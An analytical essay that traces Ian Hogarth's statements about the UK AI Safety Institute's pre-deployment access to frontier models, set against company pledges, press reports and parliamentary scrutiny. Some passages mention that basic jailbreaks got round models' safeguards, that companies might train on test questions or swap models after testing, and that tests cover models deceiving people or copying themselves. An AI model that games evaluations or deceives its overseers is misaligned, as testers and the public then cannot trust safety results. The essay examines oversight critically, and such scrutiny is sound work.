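# Ian Hogarth's public account of AI companies' pre-deployment access for the UK AI Safety Institute

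## What the companies promised, and Hogarth's role

Ian Hogarth is a technology entrepreneur and investor. In June 2023 he became chair of a new British government body for research into the risks of advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. Its staff test frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. They try to do this before release, which requires pre-deployment access, a company's permission to use a model before the public can. No British law obliges a company to give it, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the Institute still relies on the companies' goodwill. Any account of its access, including Hogarth's, therefore depends on how much the companies actually promised in two undertakings, made in June and November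 2023.

### Hogarth's appointment and interests

Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of progress in the field, since 2018. The UK government announced his appointment on 18 June 2023 in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million.

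He was also an investor in the industry his staff would examine. The UK science department's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four holdings directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three, and in Faculty, which was out of scope. He sold them at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from what happened to the companies afterwards. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. He stayed a partner at Plural, but agreed to keep out of its decisions on companies directly within the Institute's scope and not to share non-public information with outside interests.

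The Anthropic holding matters most here because Anthropic was one of the three companies that made the June pledge. The sale resolved the financial conflict, but any chair whose staff can test only what companies choose to show them still has a reason to speak well of those companies.

The body has had four names under Hogarth. It was the Foundation Model Taskforce when he joined and the Frontier AI Taskforce from September 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* reports that the government attributed the last change to a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications".

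Hogarth appears to still chair the AI Security Institute, on a later term than the UK government's register covers. The register, in a version from February 2025, gives him three consecutive terms, the first starting on 12 June 2023 and the last ending on 9 December 2025. In November 2026 the institute's website still named him as chair, with Henry de Zoete as director and Jade Leung as vice-chair. The UK government's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which announced Leung's recent move to the role, does not mention a new chair.

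### The June 2023 pledge

The companies made the pledge before Hogarth was appointed. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street in May 2023. Sunak got each of them to agree to give British officials access to their latest models before release.

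The commitment was worded more loosely in public. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, given on 12 June, the day Hogarth's first term began, Sunak (2023) named the same three companies and announced that they had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety work. He said the aim was to build better evaluations and to understand the systems' opportunities and risks. Six days later, the press notice of Hogarth's appointment repeated the phrase and specified that the taskforce would receive the access.

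"Early or priority access" was a vague basis for a testing programme. Early access suggests access before public release, but a company could give priority access by letting officials jump the queue for a product already on sale, and the "or" left the choice to the company. Sunak did not mention release dates, particular models or the length of a test, or explain what form the access would take. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

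Officials were no better informed, if TIME is right. They had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and after the speech a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the deal meant. One open point was whether the government would get model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, or only a means of sending messages to a model on the company's computers. (It asked for weights, and later dropped the request.)

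### The Bletchley testing agreement

The November undertaking covered more companies and has a longer text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). *Safety Testing* is an unsigned chair's statement, the host's written summary of what a meeting concluded. It lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and industry leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and xAI.

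According to the statement, all of these people "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The tests would address national security, safety and risks to society, and "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Developers' duties under the statement are to run their own safety tests, be transparent and deal with the risks they find. It does not commit any company to hand a model to a government.

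In the statement, governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place for frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies on the list are American. On a strict reading, this role falls to the United States for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Britain is left with a general reservation that governments may still protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory. The British part of the text concerns the Institute's readiness. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process in place in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

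Accounts of the agreement differ on how many companies joined it, mostly because of Google. The government's statement lists ten names but only nine companies, because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately, although DeepMind is part of Google. Some lists also omit xAI, Elon Musk's company. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, has nine names without xAI, which makes eight companies. One news report of the summit likewise referred to eight companies and then listed nine names. It is unclear why the shorter lists omit xAI. The company was at the summit, and UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) included it among the companies that Sunak said had granted Britain "privileged access".

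### Was there a firm promise?

On a sceptical reading, no published text binds any named company to submit its models. The chair's statement clearly does not. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called it a "non-binding agreement", and UKTN's reporter could not tell on the day whether it was voluntary or binding. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary one day, but that this was the time to move quickly without laws.

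The companies' own statements promised even less. Seven companies supplied quotations for the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, but none offered to submit a model. Altman looked forward to "working with the Institute", Amodei to "partnering closely", and Nick Clegg of Meta hoped to help develop "effective and workable benchmarks".

Perhaps the best evidence for the sceptics is in the UK government's own plan for the new body, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), presented to Parliament that same month. It notes that the leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, then adds, "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute". This wording suggests that ministers did not believe they had already secured access for the Institute.

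Ministers, however, described firmer commitments to the public and Parliament. Closing the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduces the chair's statement, changed "recognised the importance" to "have agreed to collaborate". The firmest wording came a week later in a written statement to MPs, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the science department welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the Institute and "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models".

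Informed outsiders understood it the same way. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, from the think tank Institute for Government, listed an agreement for developers "to submit their models to testing" among the summit's concrete results. The companies also had a chance to object, since their chief executives supplied friendly quotations for the government's press releases on the day Sunak announced a deal, but none of them corrected him there.

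Part of this dispute comes from confusing whether a promise was enforceable with whether anyone made one. "Non-binding" means only that a promise can't be enforced, and a company can still break such a promise. The evidence that a promise existed is much better for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic than for the other companies. It includes a reported meeting, wording they negotiated, and a public announcement that named them. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Inflection and xAI, there is little beyond the government's description of what they had agreed to at Bletchley.

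Whether a critic can fairly accuse a company of breaking a promise by launching a major model without first showing it to the Institute depends on how the undertakings are read. If the ministers described them accurately, the company went back on its word, but if the sceptics are right, it only fell short of an aim it had publicly endorsed. For the three June companies, "broken" seems a fair description of a flat refusal, at least if TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting is correct, though a company could still point to that "or" in its defence. For the others, the record does not support so strong a word. "Broken" also fits badly for any company that gave late or limited access, since neither undertaking set a minimum.

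### Four questions about access

The
 statement "the Institute had access" can be true and still leave out most of what a reader would want to know. It involves at least four separate questions.

The most basic question is whether the company gave access to the model at all. The next is lead time, the number of days or weeks between the start of testing and the launch, because testers who find something alarming just before a release can do little about it. The third is depth of access. A tester who can only send messages sees what an ordinary user would see, perhaps with some safeguards switched off, whereas one who has the weights can study the model's inner workings and retrain it.

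From the start, the government had limited its ambitions for how far the Institute's results could influence a release. In its plan for the Institute, the UK government wrote that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and that its evaluations were not a pass/fail test. The Institute could inform a company and try to persuade it, but could not stop a launch. Its influence therefore depended on findings arriving in time and on the company choosing to act, and the government promised only to develop "processes" for this.

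An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a company, Larkfield, plans to launch a model on a Wednesday and gives the Institute a login the Thursday before. The testers can send messages to the finished model with its safeguards on. They ask for a version without the safeguards but do not get one. By Monday they have found a way to rephrase questions so that the model gives usable advice on making a toxic chemical. They tell Larkfield on Tuesday. Larkfield launches on Wednesday as planned and fixes the fault three weeks later.

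Larkfield gave the British government access to its model six days before release. The access had little depth, and the findings did not influence the launch, though they led to improvements in the product afterwards. The company could truthfully announce that the government tested its model before the public got it, and a newspaper could truthfully report that the testers had less than a week and that the company launched despite what they found. Both accounts would be consistent with the Bletchley statement, which provides for tests before deployment but sets no standard for them.

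Suppose Larkfield had instead launched the model first and, the next morning, lent the Institute the full weights for two months, ahead of any other outside researcher. The Institute would learn far more about the model, and Larkfield could even claim to have kept to the letter of the June pledge, because this is priority access. But it would not be pre-deployment access, and people could use the model before the government had run any tests.

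## What Hogarth said, 2023 to 2025

Hogarth described the Institute's access to companies' models mainly in four progress reports, which he published between September 2023 and May 2024. He wrote them in the first person and modelled them on the updates that start-ups send to investors, as he explained in the second report. They are mostly about recruitment, and each has only a few sentences about access. Those sentences are nearly everything he appears to have said in public on the subject.

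In a short statement in the UK government's June 2023 press notice of his appointment, Hogarth said that AI safety had been under-resourced and that he was honoured to chair the taskforce, but he did not mention access.

### September 2023: "deep model access"

The first report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) came out on 7 September, eleven weeks after Hogarth started work. He wanted government researchers to have the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. He wrote that, as the Prime Minister had announced, these companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that his researchers would not be "constrained in their ability to work on model evaluations".

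Hogarth was describing a promise, and he did not claim that anyone on his staff had yet used an unreleased model. He also changed the promise, leaving out the timing, on which pre-deployment testing depends, and adding a depth of access that Sunak had not announced.

Hogarth may have known more than the public did about what the companies were offering, but the private talks do not seem to have been going well. According to TIME's 2025 article on the Institute, relations with the companies grew strained in the weeks after Sunak's speech because officials had asked for model weights, which the companies would not consider handing over. Officials dropped the request when they saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they conceded in private that they should never have asked. TIME does not say when they dropped it, so Hogarth may have written "deep" while the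 request was still open. In January 2025 the Institute still lacked the access it would need to study the weights of frontier models.

Hogarth was more guarded with journalists. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), a profile published on the same day as the first report, reported that he had declined to share details of what type of access, "if any", the government had secured. The interview had taken place about two months after Sunak's announcement. His refusal is compatible with the report, since a company can commit to giving access and not yet have given it. It is weak evidence that he had nothing to announce, because a chair who is still negotiating has good reason to keep quiet either way. Still, anyone who read only the report would probably have assumed more than Hogarth was willing to tell a reporter.

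Five days later he appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee at the first hearing of its inquiry into large language models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Hogarth told the peers that private companies now defined the frontier of AI and also assessed its safety. He gave the example of the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI summarised its own safety tests. He thought OpenAI had made "a really earnest effort", but that it was "not a tenable situation moving forward" for leaders of such companies to be "marking their own homework". He had also used the homework phrase in the first report, and the UK government borrowed it in November for the press release that launched the Institute.

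At the hearing, Hogarth did not mention the June pledge or say whether the taskforce could use any company's unreleased models, but the peers did not ask him about either. They asked about his advisory board, budget and investments, and whether Britain should build its own language model.

Several of his answers came close to the subject of access, however. He told the committee that his new recruits, including ten with frontier expertise, meant that the government could "start to mark the homework" by running its own evaluations. When the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked what the public would get for £100 million, he praised the civil servants he had worked with and said, "The bit that is missing is the technical expertise". He complained that outsiders "literally do not know" what data OpenAI used to train closed models such as GPT-4, but did not say what his own staff were able to see. He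 presented the problem as a shortage of skilled people. That shortage was real, but skilled people also need models to test, and only the companies can supply those before release.

### October 2023: working "to secure" access

The second report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) appeared on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In it, Hogarth wrote that several large AI companies had committed in June to giving the government "early and deeper access to their models", and that his team had since been working with them "to secure this world first model access".

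In this version, Hogarth again used "early", but without the original "or priority", and he changed "deep" to "deeper" without saying deeper than what. The most informative word is "secure", because it implies that at least part of the access was still missing after 18 weeks. He was more candid about access here than in any of the other reports.

The admission is easy to miss because it comes well down the page and Hogarth moved straight on to computing power, remarking that "model access is only one part of the picture". He left access out of the list of achievements at the top of the report. Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the government web page that introduces the report, also omits access from its list, which covers recruitment, partnerships, a supercomputer in Bristol and a research programme.

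Three days later, at the close of the summit, Sunak said Britain already had access. He and Hogarth could both have been right if the taskforce had obtained some access by then and was negotiating for more. Hogarth's report neither confirms this nor rules it out.

Hogarth also said the matter was urgent because he expected that in the first half of 2024 "a small handful of companies" would finish training models that could be another significant jump in capability. He thought it critical that someone independent assess new models before and after deployment. On his timetable, the taskforce had a few months to turn the pledge into working access.

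### February 2024: testing has "started"

In his third report, *AI Safety Institute*, published on 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) claimed for the first time that testing was under way. He wrote that companies had agreed at Bletchley that governments should test their models before release, and that the Institute was now acting on that agreement. "We have started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies", he added.

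Taken literally, Hogarth's statement means that his staff had begun testing unreleased models from more than one company. He did not say that they had finished any of the tests. He also did not name a model or a company, or describe how the testers accessed the models.

Hogarth may also have used the plural loosely. The head of a new testing programme might well write of "models from leading AI companies" when his staff had so far tested only one. His description of the tests reads more like a plan than a record of work done, because it is in the future tense. He wrote that they "will focus on" four areas: misuse, especially chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on individuals and society; the ability of AI systems to act on their own, for instance by copying themselves or deceiving people; and the strength of safeguards.

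The technology industry's trade association, techUK, summarised Hogarth's report in *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, which describes the Institute as testing systems "for companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind". Hogarth had not connected either company with the tests. His report mentions Google DeepMind mainly as the former employer of Geoffrey Irving, a new research director, and does not mention Anthropic. techUK may have had its own information, or may have taken the names from the list of companies at Bletchley.

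### May 2024: one model and "real engagement"

Hogarth wrote the last of the four, the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), for the AI summit in Seoul that May. Under the heading "…and now we ship", he announced the Institute's first published test results. The Institute ran the tests in April on models already available to the public, so it had not needed early access. The testers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked.

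Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the Institute had tested five models but declined to name them or their makers. It quoted Hogarth saying this was "the first time we've been able to share some details" of the evaluations with the public. His phrasing suggests that something had prevented this earlier, perhaps confidentiality or only unfinished work. In a later post, the Institute referred to published results for four models. Outsiders cannot easily reconcile the two figures because they do not know which models the Institute tested.

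Hogarth wrote that the April exercise was not the Institute's first pre-deployment test. As the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, he wrote, "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed". He added that there had been "real engagement from the leading companies in the field" and that the Institute would "share more in due course".

The sentence about the frontier model is the strongest factual claim in the four reports. It describes a test that staff ran on a model the public did not yet have. But "before it was deployed" could mean two months or two days before, and Hogarth did not say whether the company learned anything from the results or changed anything in response.

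"Real engagement" is a much weaker claim than "access". A company that attends meetings, negotiates terms for months and then launches its model without letting the Institute test it has still engaged with the Institute. Hogarth used the phrase soon after press reports that most leading developers had not given the Institute their newest models before release, and he neither disputed those reports nor mentioned them. If the companies had been supplying models routinely, "access" would have been the obvious word and a better answer to the critics. He was probably describing a mixed record in terms that no company could object to.

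### How the wording changed

In the first report, in September, the companies had "committed" to access. In the second, in October, Hogarth's team was working "to secure" it. By the third, testing had "started", and in the fourth the Institute "ran" its tests on a model. Progress was probably steady from October onwards, but the October report showed that a commitment Hogarth had presented as settled in September still needed work.

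Hogarth referred to "models" in February but to "a frontier model" in May. He may have overstated the number in February, or his staff may have started on several models and finished with only one. But in May he was repeating what the Chancellor had already made public, and there may have been other tests that he was not free to mention. In the later post that counted four published models, the AI Safety Institute also wrote that it had "conducted several pre-deployment tests", which fits any of these explanations. The change in wording does not prove that the February claim was wrong, but Hogarth's reports alone clearly support only one completed test.

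His summaries of Bletchley changed too. In February he wrote that nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models "before and after they are released". In May, in a list of the year's achievements, he wrote that eleven countries and the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", without mentioning release. The May version is more likely a shorter summary than a retreat, because later in the same report he linked "the testing agreement at Bletchley" directly to pre-deployment testing. A retreat is still possible, since companies were being criticised at the time for withholding models. But the May wording is also closer to the loose text of the summit statement, so if either summary departed from the agreement, it was February's.

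Hogarth did not name a tested model or a company that had refused access in any of the reports, give a lead time, or describe the depth of access his testers got. He was more precise about staff, saying he would hold himself accountable by counting his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which he later called "our core KPI". The figure rose from 3 years in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 in October and 168 in January 2024. He published no comparable figure for access, such as the number of unreleased models tested or the average number of days before launch.

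Commercial confidentiality explains why Hogarth left out names, but it explains the missing totals less well, though there were so few leading developers in 2024 that even a count might have revealed who was not cooperating. He could, however, have described the general terms of access without identifying anyone. TIME reported some of these terms in 2025. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the Institute's tests on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves, because some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, and asked, for example, about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. The terms reflect rather well on both sides, and knowing them would have helped readers a good deal in judging how far to trust the results.

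### After the fourth report

Hogarth does not seem to have written a fifth report. According to TIME, Jade Leung, then the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer, and Oliver Ilott, its director, wrote the review of its first year that the Institute published in November 2024. Hogarth appears not to have discussed access in any detail in an interview or article during the rest of 2024 or in 2025. Any further details the Institute shared about its pre-deployment tests "in due course" seem to have come from other people.

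Hogarth's remarks were general. In January 2025 he told TIME that "work on AI safety is a global public good" and that no company or country could succeed alone. He was arguing for cooperation, without saying whether companies were cooperating. Irving, by then chief scientist, discussed access in the same article. He said that the Institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them. He also said that wanting to preserve its relationships with the companies was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A month later, when the body became the AI Security Institute, SC Media UK published a statement from Hogarth about its focus.

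### How much weight the reports can bear

The government's website labels each of the first three reports an "Independent report", although Hogarth chaired the body he was describing. He also used the reports to recruit, with links to vacancies and appeals to apply.

His investments are a smaller worry, because he gave up any personal gain from those directly within the taskforce's scope. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the science department's most senior civil servant, and that there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to take an unpaid job. He also implied that some sales were still going through, so he may not have finished divesting when he published the first report. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) still mentioned his early backing of Anthropic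 three years later.

The reports are most reliable where Hogarth stated a plain fact that others could contradict. His claim that the Institute tested a frontier model before its release is credible because staff, ministers and at least one company would have known if it were false. His admission in October 2023 that he was still trying to secure access is also credible, because it was inconvenient for a government about to host a summit on the subject.

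Hogarth's public statements are a poor guide to how the companies behaved. He needed the companies' goodwill, so he had reason to write of "real engagement" whether they were giving his staff everything the staff asked for or only half of it, and he would have gained little by naming a company that refused. His silence about refusals is therefore almost no evidence that there were none. Outsiders can't settle the question from the Institute's research either, because the Institute keeps much of it private and, as The Star reported in 2026, shares that part only with certain government agencies and companies.

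## What the press and Parliament reported in 2024

Hogarth's reports did not name any company that had refused access. The Financial Times in February 2024 and Politico in April tried to find out which companies were cooperating, and both relied on anonymous sources. MPs then took up the question.

### February: companies ask for clarity

The Financial Times had published its story by 7 February 2024, two days after Hogarth's third report. Gale (2024) summarised it for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* and described the newspaper's sources as people "familiar with the process". They said the companies wanted to know how long the Institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. The companies also wanted the Institute to work faster. Sources close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged them to change a product or delay its release because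 of a test.

The companies asked how long the tests would take, so they presumably expected them to happen, and this report did not describe refusals. Some testing seems to have begun. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* gave Google's Gemini Ultra as an example of an unreleased model that the Institute was testing. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the British government had access to its models for research and safety, according to LatestLY (2024), an Indian news site. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

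The companies' questions were fair. A developer planning a launch needs to know whether a test will last a week or two months, and the Bletchley statement set neither a length for tests nor a procedure for dealing with faults. If the sources were right, the government still had not explained these basics to the companies three months after the summit.

A government spokesperson replied that testing was "already under way", that the Institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate", and that the government would expect them to act on any risks "ahead of launching". According to Gale, Hogarth "countered" the story in a LinkedIn post. The post repeated a passage from his third report almost word for word, so he may have been publicising the report rather than answering the newspaper. Either way, he did not address what the companies had asked.

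### April: a question in the Commons, then Politico

Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records an exchange on 17 April between Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary. Clark said that leading developers were about to release more sophisticated models. He asked Donelan to confirm that the Institute had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and to say whether developers had made changes when the Institute requested them.

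Donelan did not confirm either point. She said the Institute was the first in the world to be doing "pre and post-deployment testing", but that she could not discuss which models because this was "highly commercially sensitive information". She assured MPs that "where risks are found, we expect relevant action to be taken". In February the government's spokesperson had said much the same, with the important addition that the action should come before launch. Donelan may have left this out simply to shorten the government's usual wording.

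Her reticence is only weak evidence that some leading developers had given access and others had not. If all of them had, she could have said so without revealing much about any one product, whereas a "no" would have invited MPs to ask who was refusing. But ministers often decline to discuss commercial dealings even when the news is good.

Politico published its report two days later, on 19 April, under the headline "Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal". According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI "had yet to grant access" to unreleased models. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote more harshly in a newsletter that the three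 companies had "failed to share their models" and that the commitments seemed to have "fallen through".

On the evidence available in April 2024, the charge of launching a major model untested by the Institute was much stronger against Anthropic than against OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, and the Center for AI Safety reported that the Institute had no window to test it before release. Politico's claim about OpenAI and Meta, based on four people close to the matter, concerned models that had not yet been released, so both companies could still have given the Institute access before launch.

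### The companies' explanations

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He also said that Anthropic was working with the Institute on how governments might do it. His remark fits the Financial Times's account of companies that did not know how long a test would last. Google DeepMind had nevertheless managed it, perhaps because its London headquarters made the practical arrangements easier.

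Meta objected to the number of governments involved. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, a Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made a narrower argument to Politico, saying that companies could not satisfy separate testers in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Meta's objection has some basis in the Bletchley statement, which linked each government's role to models developed in its own country. The British and American institutes had announced a partnership that month. The Center thought the partnership weakened Meta's case, but a company could equally argue that one test in America should now serve both governments.

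Others at the companies mentioned the risks that trade secrets would leak and that tests would delay releases. Secrecy is a stronger objection to handing over model weights than to letting testers send the model messages, although even that access reveals what an unannounced product can do. Delay does hurt a company racing its competitors, but the pressure to release quickly is also one reason governments wanted testers who did not work for the companies.

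None of these explanations, at least as others reported them, included a denial that the companies had promised anything. Some of the newsletter's readers still doubted that there had ever been a firm commitment, and its writer reworded the opening to describe the evidence for a commitment more clearly.

### What the committee knew

The Commons committee published its report on 28 May, after the government called a general election. The committee was "concerned by suggestions" that the Institute had been unable to test unreleased models, and thought this would, "if true", undermine the Institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI.

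The committee asked the government to disclose which models the Institute had tested before release, how it had tested them, what it had found, and whether any developers had made changes as a result or declined to. It also asked the government to explain any failure to get access and to name any developer that had refused it, along with the developer's justification. Hogarth had published almost none of this information in his four reports.

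The committee does not appear to have had its own evidence that companies had refused access. Its inquiry heard from 33 witnesses and received more than 100 written submissions, but its report cites only Politico for the refusals and only the Commons exchange for Donelan's failure to confirm which models the Institute would test. The committee questioned Donelan at length in December 2023 (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023), but that was four months before Politico's story.

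However, Greg Clark asked his question in the Commons two days before Politico published, so he may have heard something privately. The approaching releases may equally have prompted him, and they were the only reason he gave.

The press notice from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, was less careful than the committee's report. The report refers to a "reported agreement" at Bletchley and says "if any developers have refused access". In the notice, Clark stated as fact that the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the Institute. The committee, the Center for AI Safety and other critics were all repeating the same article, so their repetition adds no evidence for its claims. Someone who read only the notice could easily conclude that MPs had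 investigated the refusals and confirmed them.

Computer Weekly reported in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* that it had asked the science department whether the Institute had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, and had received no response. Departments say little during election campaigns, so little can be inferred from the silence. The new Labour government's formal reply to the committee did not appear until 10 January 2025.

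### How the terms of access came about

Six days after that reply, TIME published an account of the negotiations that followed the June 2023 pledge. The magazine did not name its sources for the negotiations, but Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, spoke on the record about the testing.

The question of weights was still open at the start. Officials also did not know whether the companies would put their models on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or biological weapons, or only provide a link to a model on their own machines, where company employees could see what the testers typed.

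The companies refused to hand over model weights because the weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions on security to stop hostile actors from stealing them. They also feared that if Britain had the weights, other governments, democratic or not, could ask for them too.

Officials settled for a chat interface, an early sign of how little leverage they had. According to TIME, they believed it was far better to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access altogether.

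Under the later compromise on logs and classified material, testers asked the models about harmless substitutes for dangerous things. Irving said this can work because a model that can design advanced experiments with a harmless virus can do the same with a dangerous one.

Hogarth wrote in September 2023 that "deep model access" would leave his researchers unconstrained in their work on evaluations. That phrase looks too strong beside Irving's 2025 account. Irving said that testers could find dangers but could not confidently rule them out, and he thought that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could be done only at the companies, "at least with the current level of access".

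In Hogarth's defence, ordinary customers do not get to test without logs, and the terms may have included other privileges that nobody has made public. Still, few readers would have taken "deep" to mean access through a chat window.

### The case against voluntary access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published *Safety first?* on 17 May 2024. The paper argued that a voluntary system could not give the public proper assurance even when companies cooperated, so the problem was not only that some had held back. The institute's researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations.

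The researchers argued that a company can train a model on the questions testers will use, which makes a good score meaningless. Small changes to a product can also alter a model's behaviour or override its safeguards, so a test of one version may reveal little about a later one. The researchers warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one model and the public gets another. A model's safety also depends on the products companies build with it and how people use them, which a laboratory test cannot fully capture.

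If the Institute gets a model earlier, the company has more time to fix what the testers find, but the model is also likely to change more before launch. Besides a longer lead time, testers therefore need to see the later versions, or at least to know what has changed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also wrote, citing "recent reporting", that three of the four major developers had not provided the access that the AI Safety Institute had requested. Even companies that cooperated usually let testers only send messages to a model through an API, without seeing its training data. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that current tests suited companies better than the public, because companies focus on performance and on faults that might embarrass them. The AI Safety Institute also had no power to stop a release or attach conditions to it. The researchers compared this to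 letting drug companies set the standards for their own medicines while the regulator had no power to deny approval.

They proposed laws to require companies to provide models, training data and documentation, and to let the AI Safety Institute and regulators block releases that seemed too dangerous. Britain could impose the access rules alone, as a condition of selling to a market of nearly 70 million people, though they also wanted it to work with America and the European Union.

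The argument for a legal duty is persuasive on access. Such a duty would have removed the uncertainty over what the companies had promised, and a company could not have avoided it by saying that its main relationship was with another government. But companies might have delayed their products in Britain or done only what the law required.

The claim that testing is "only meaningful" with the power to block a release goes too far. A tester who finds a fault can persuade the company to fix it, and governments can learn from the results when they write laws. New powers also would not have fixed the technical weaknesses that the same researchers described, and a regulator that relies on an unreliable test may block the wrong model.

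The AI Safety Institute accepted some of the criticism of its methods. Computer Weekly quoted it as being "acutely aware" that models might behave differently in ordinary use, and as saying that its work gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. Its response did not address companies that withheld their models.

### Hogarth's silence about the refusals

Hogarth's fourth report, which referred to "real engagement" from the companies, came out three days after the Ada Lovelace Institute's article. The AI Safety Institute's summary of the report mentioned a San Francisco office, a partnership with Canada and a technical team of more than 30 researchers. Hogarth did not mention that, according to Politico, three leading developers had yet to give access.

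The criticism is that a progress report should have addressed such a serious claim about the AI Safety Institute's central task, if only to dispute it. No prominent critic seems to have made this complaint about Hogarth by name. But his report falls short of the standard set by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had written that "any clear-eyed assessment" of the AI Safety Institute's first six months must acknowledge both the weakness of the tests and the companies' non-compliance.

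The report is consistent with Politico's story that only one company had given access, since it mentions one completed test before release. But a reader who knew only Hogarth's account would not have learned that, according to Politico, the other companies had not given access.

One possible explanation is confidentiality. Donelan cited commercial sensitivity in April 2024, and a minister gave a similar answer almost two years later. Asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given pre-deployment access, the minister said in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". We can only infer that Hogarth had the same reason, and confidentiality would not have stopped him from writing that some unnamed companies had yet to give access, as his October 2023 report had come close to doing.

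Another possible reply is that talks were still under way and a public complaint might have spoiled them. Jack Clark's remark to Politico is evidence of talks with Anthropic. TIME also reported that the Institute went on to test models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, which supports the idea. There is no public evidence of how far the talks had got in May, or that they affected what Hogarth wrote. This reply does him the most credit, because a chair who expects a company to agree within weeks has a good reason not to criticise it publicly.

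The last possible explanation for the silence is that the Institute depends on companies' goodwill, as Irving acknowledged to TIME. He was describing the system in general, not explaining Hogarth's report, so this link is also an inference, though a fairly safe one. Dependence on goodwill is an uncomfortable defence, because it would excuse silence about any refusal, however serious, for as long as access remained voluntary.

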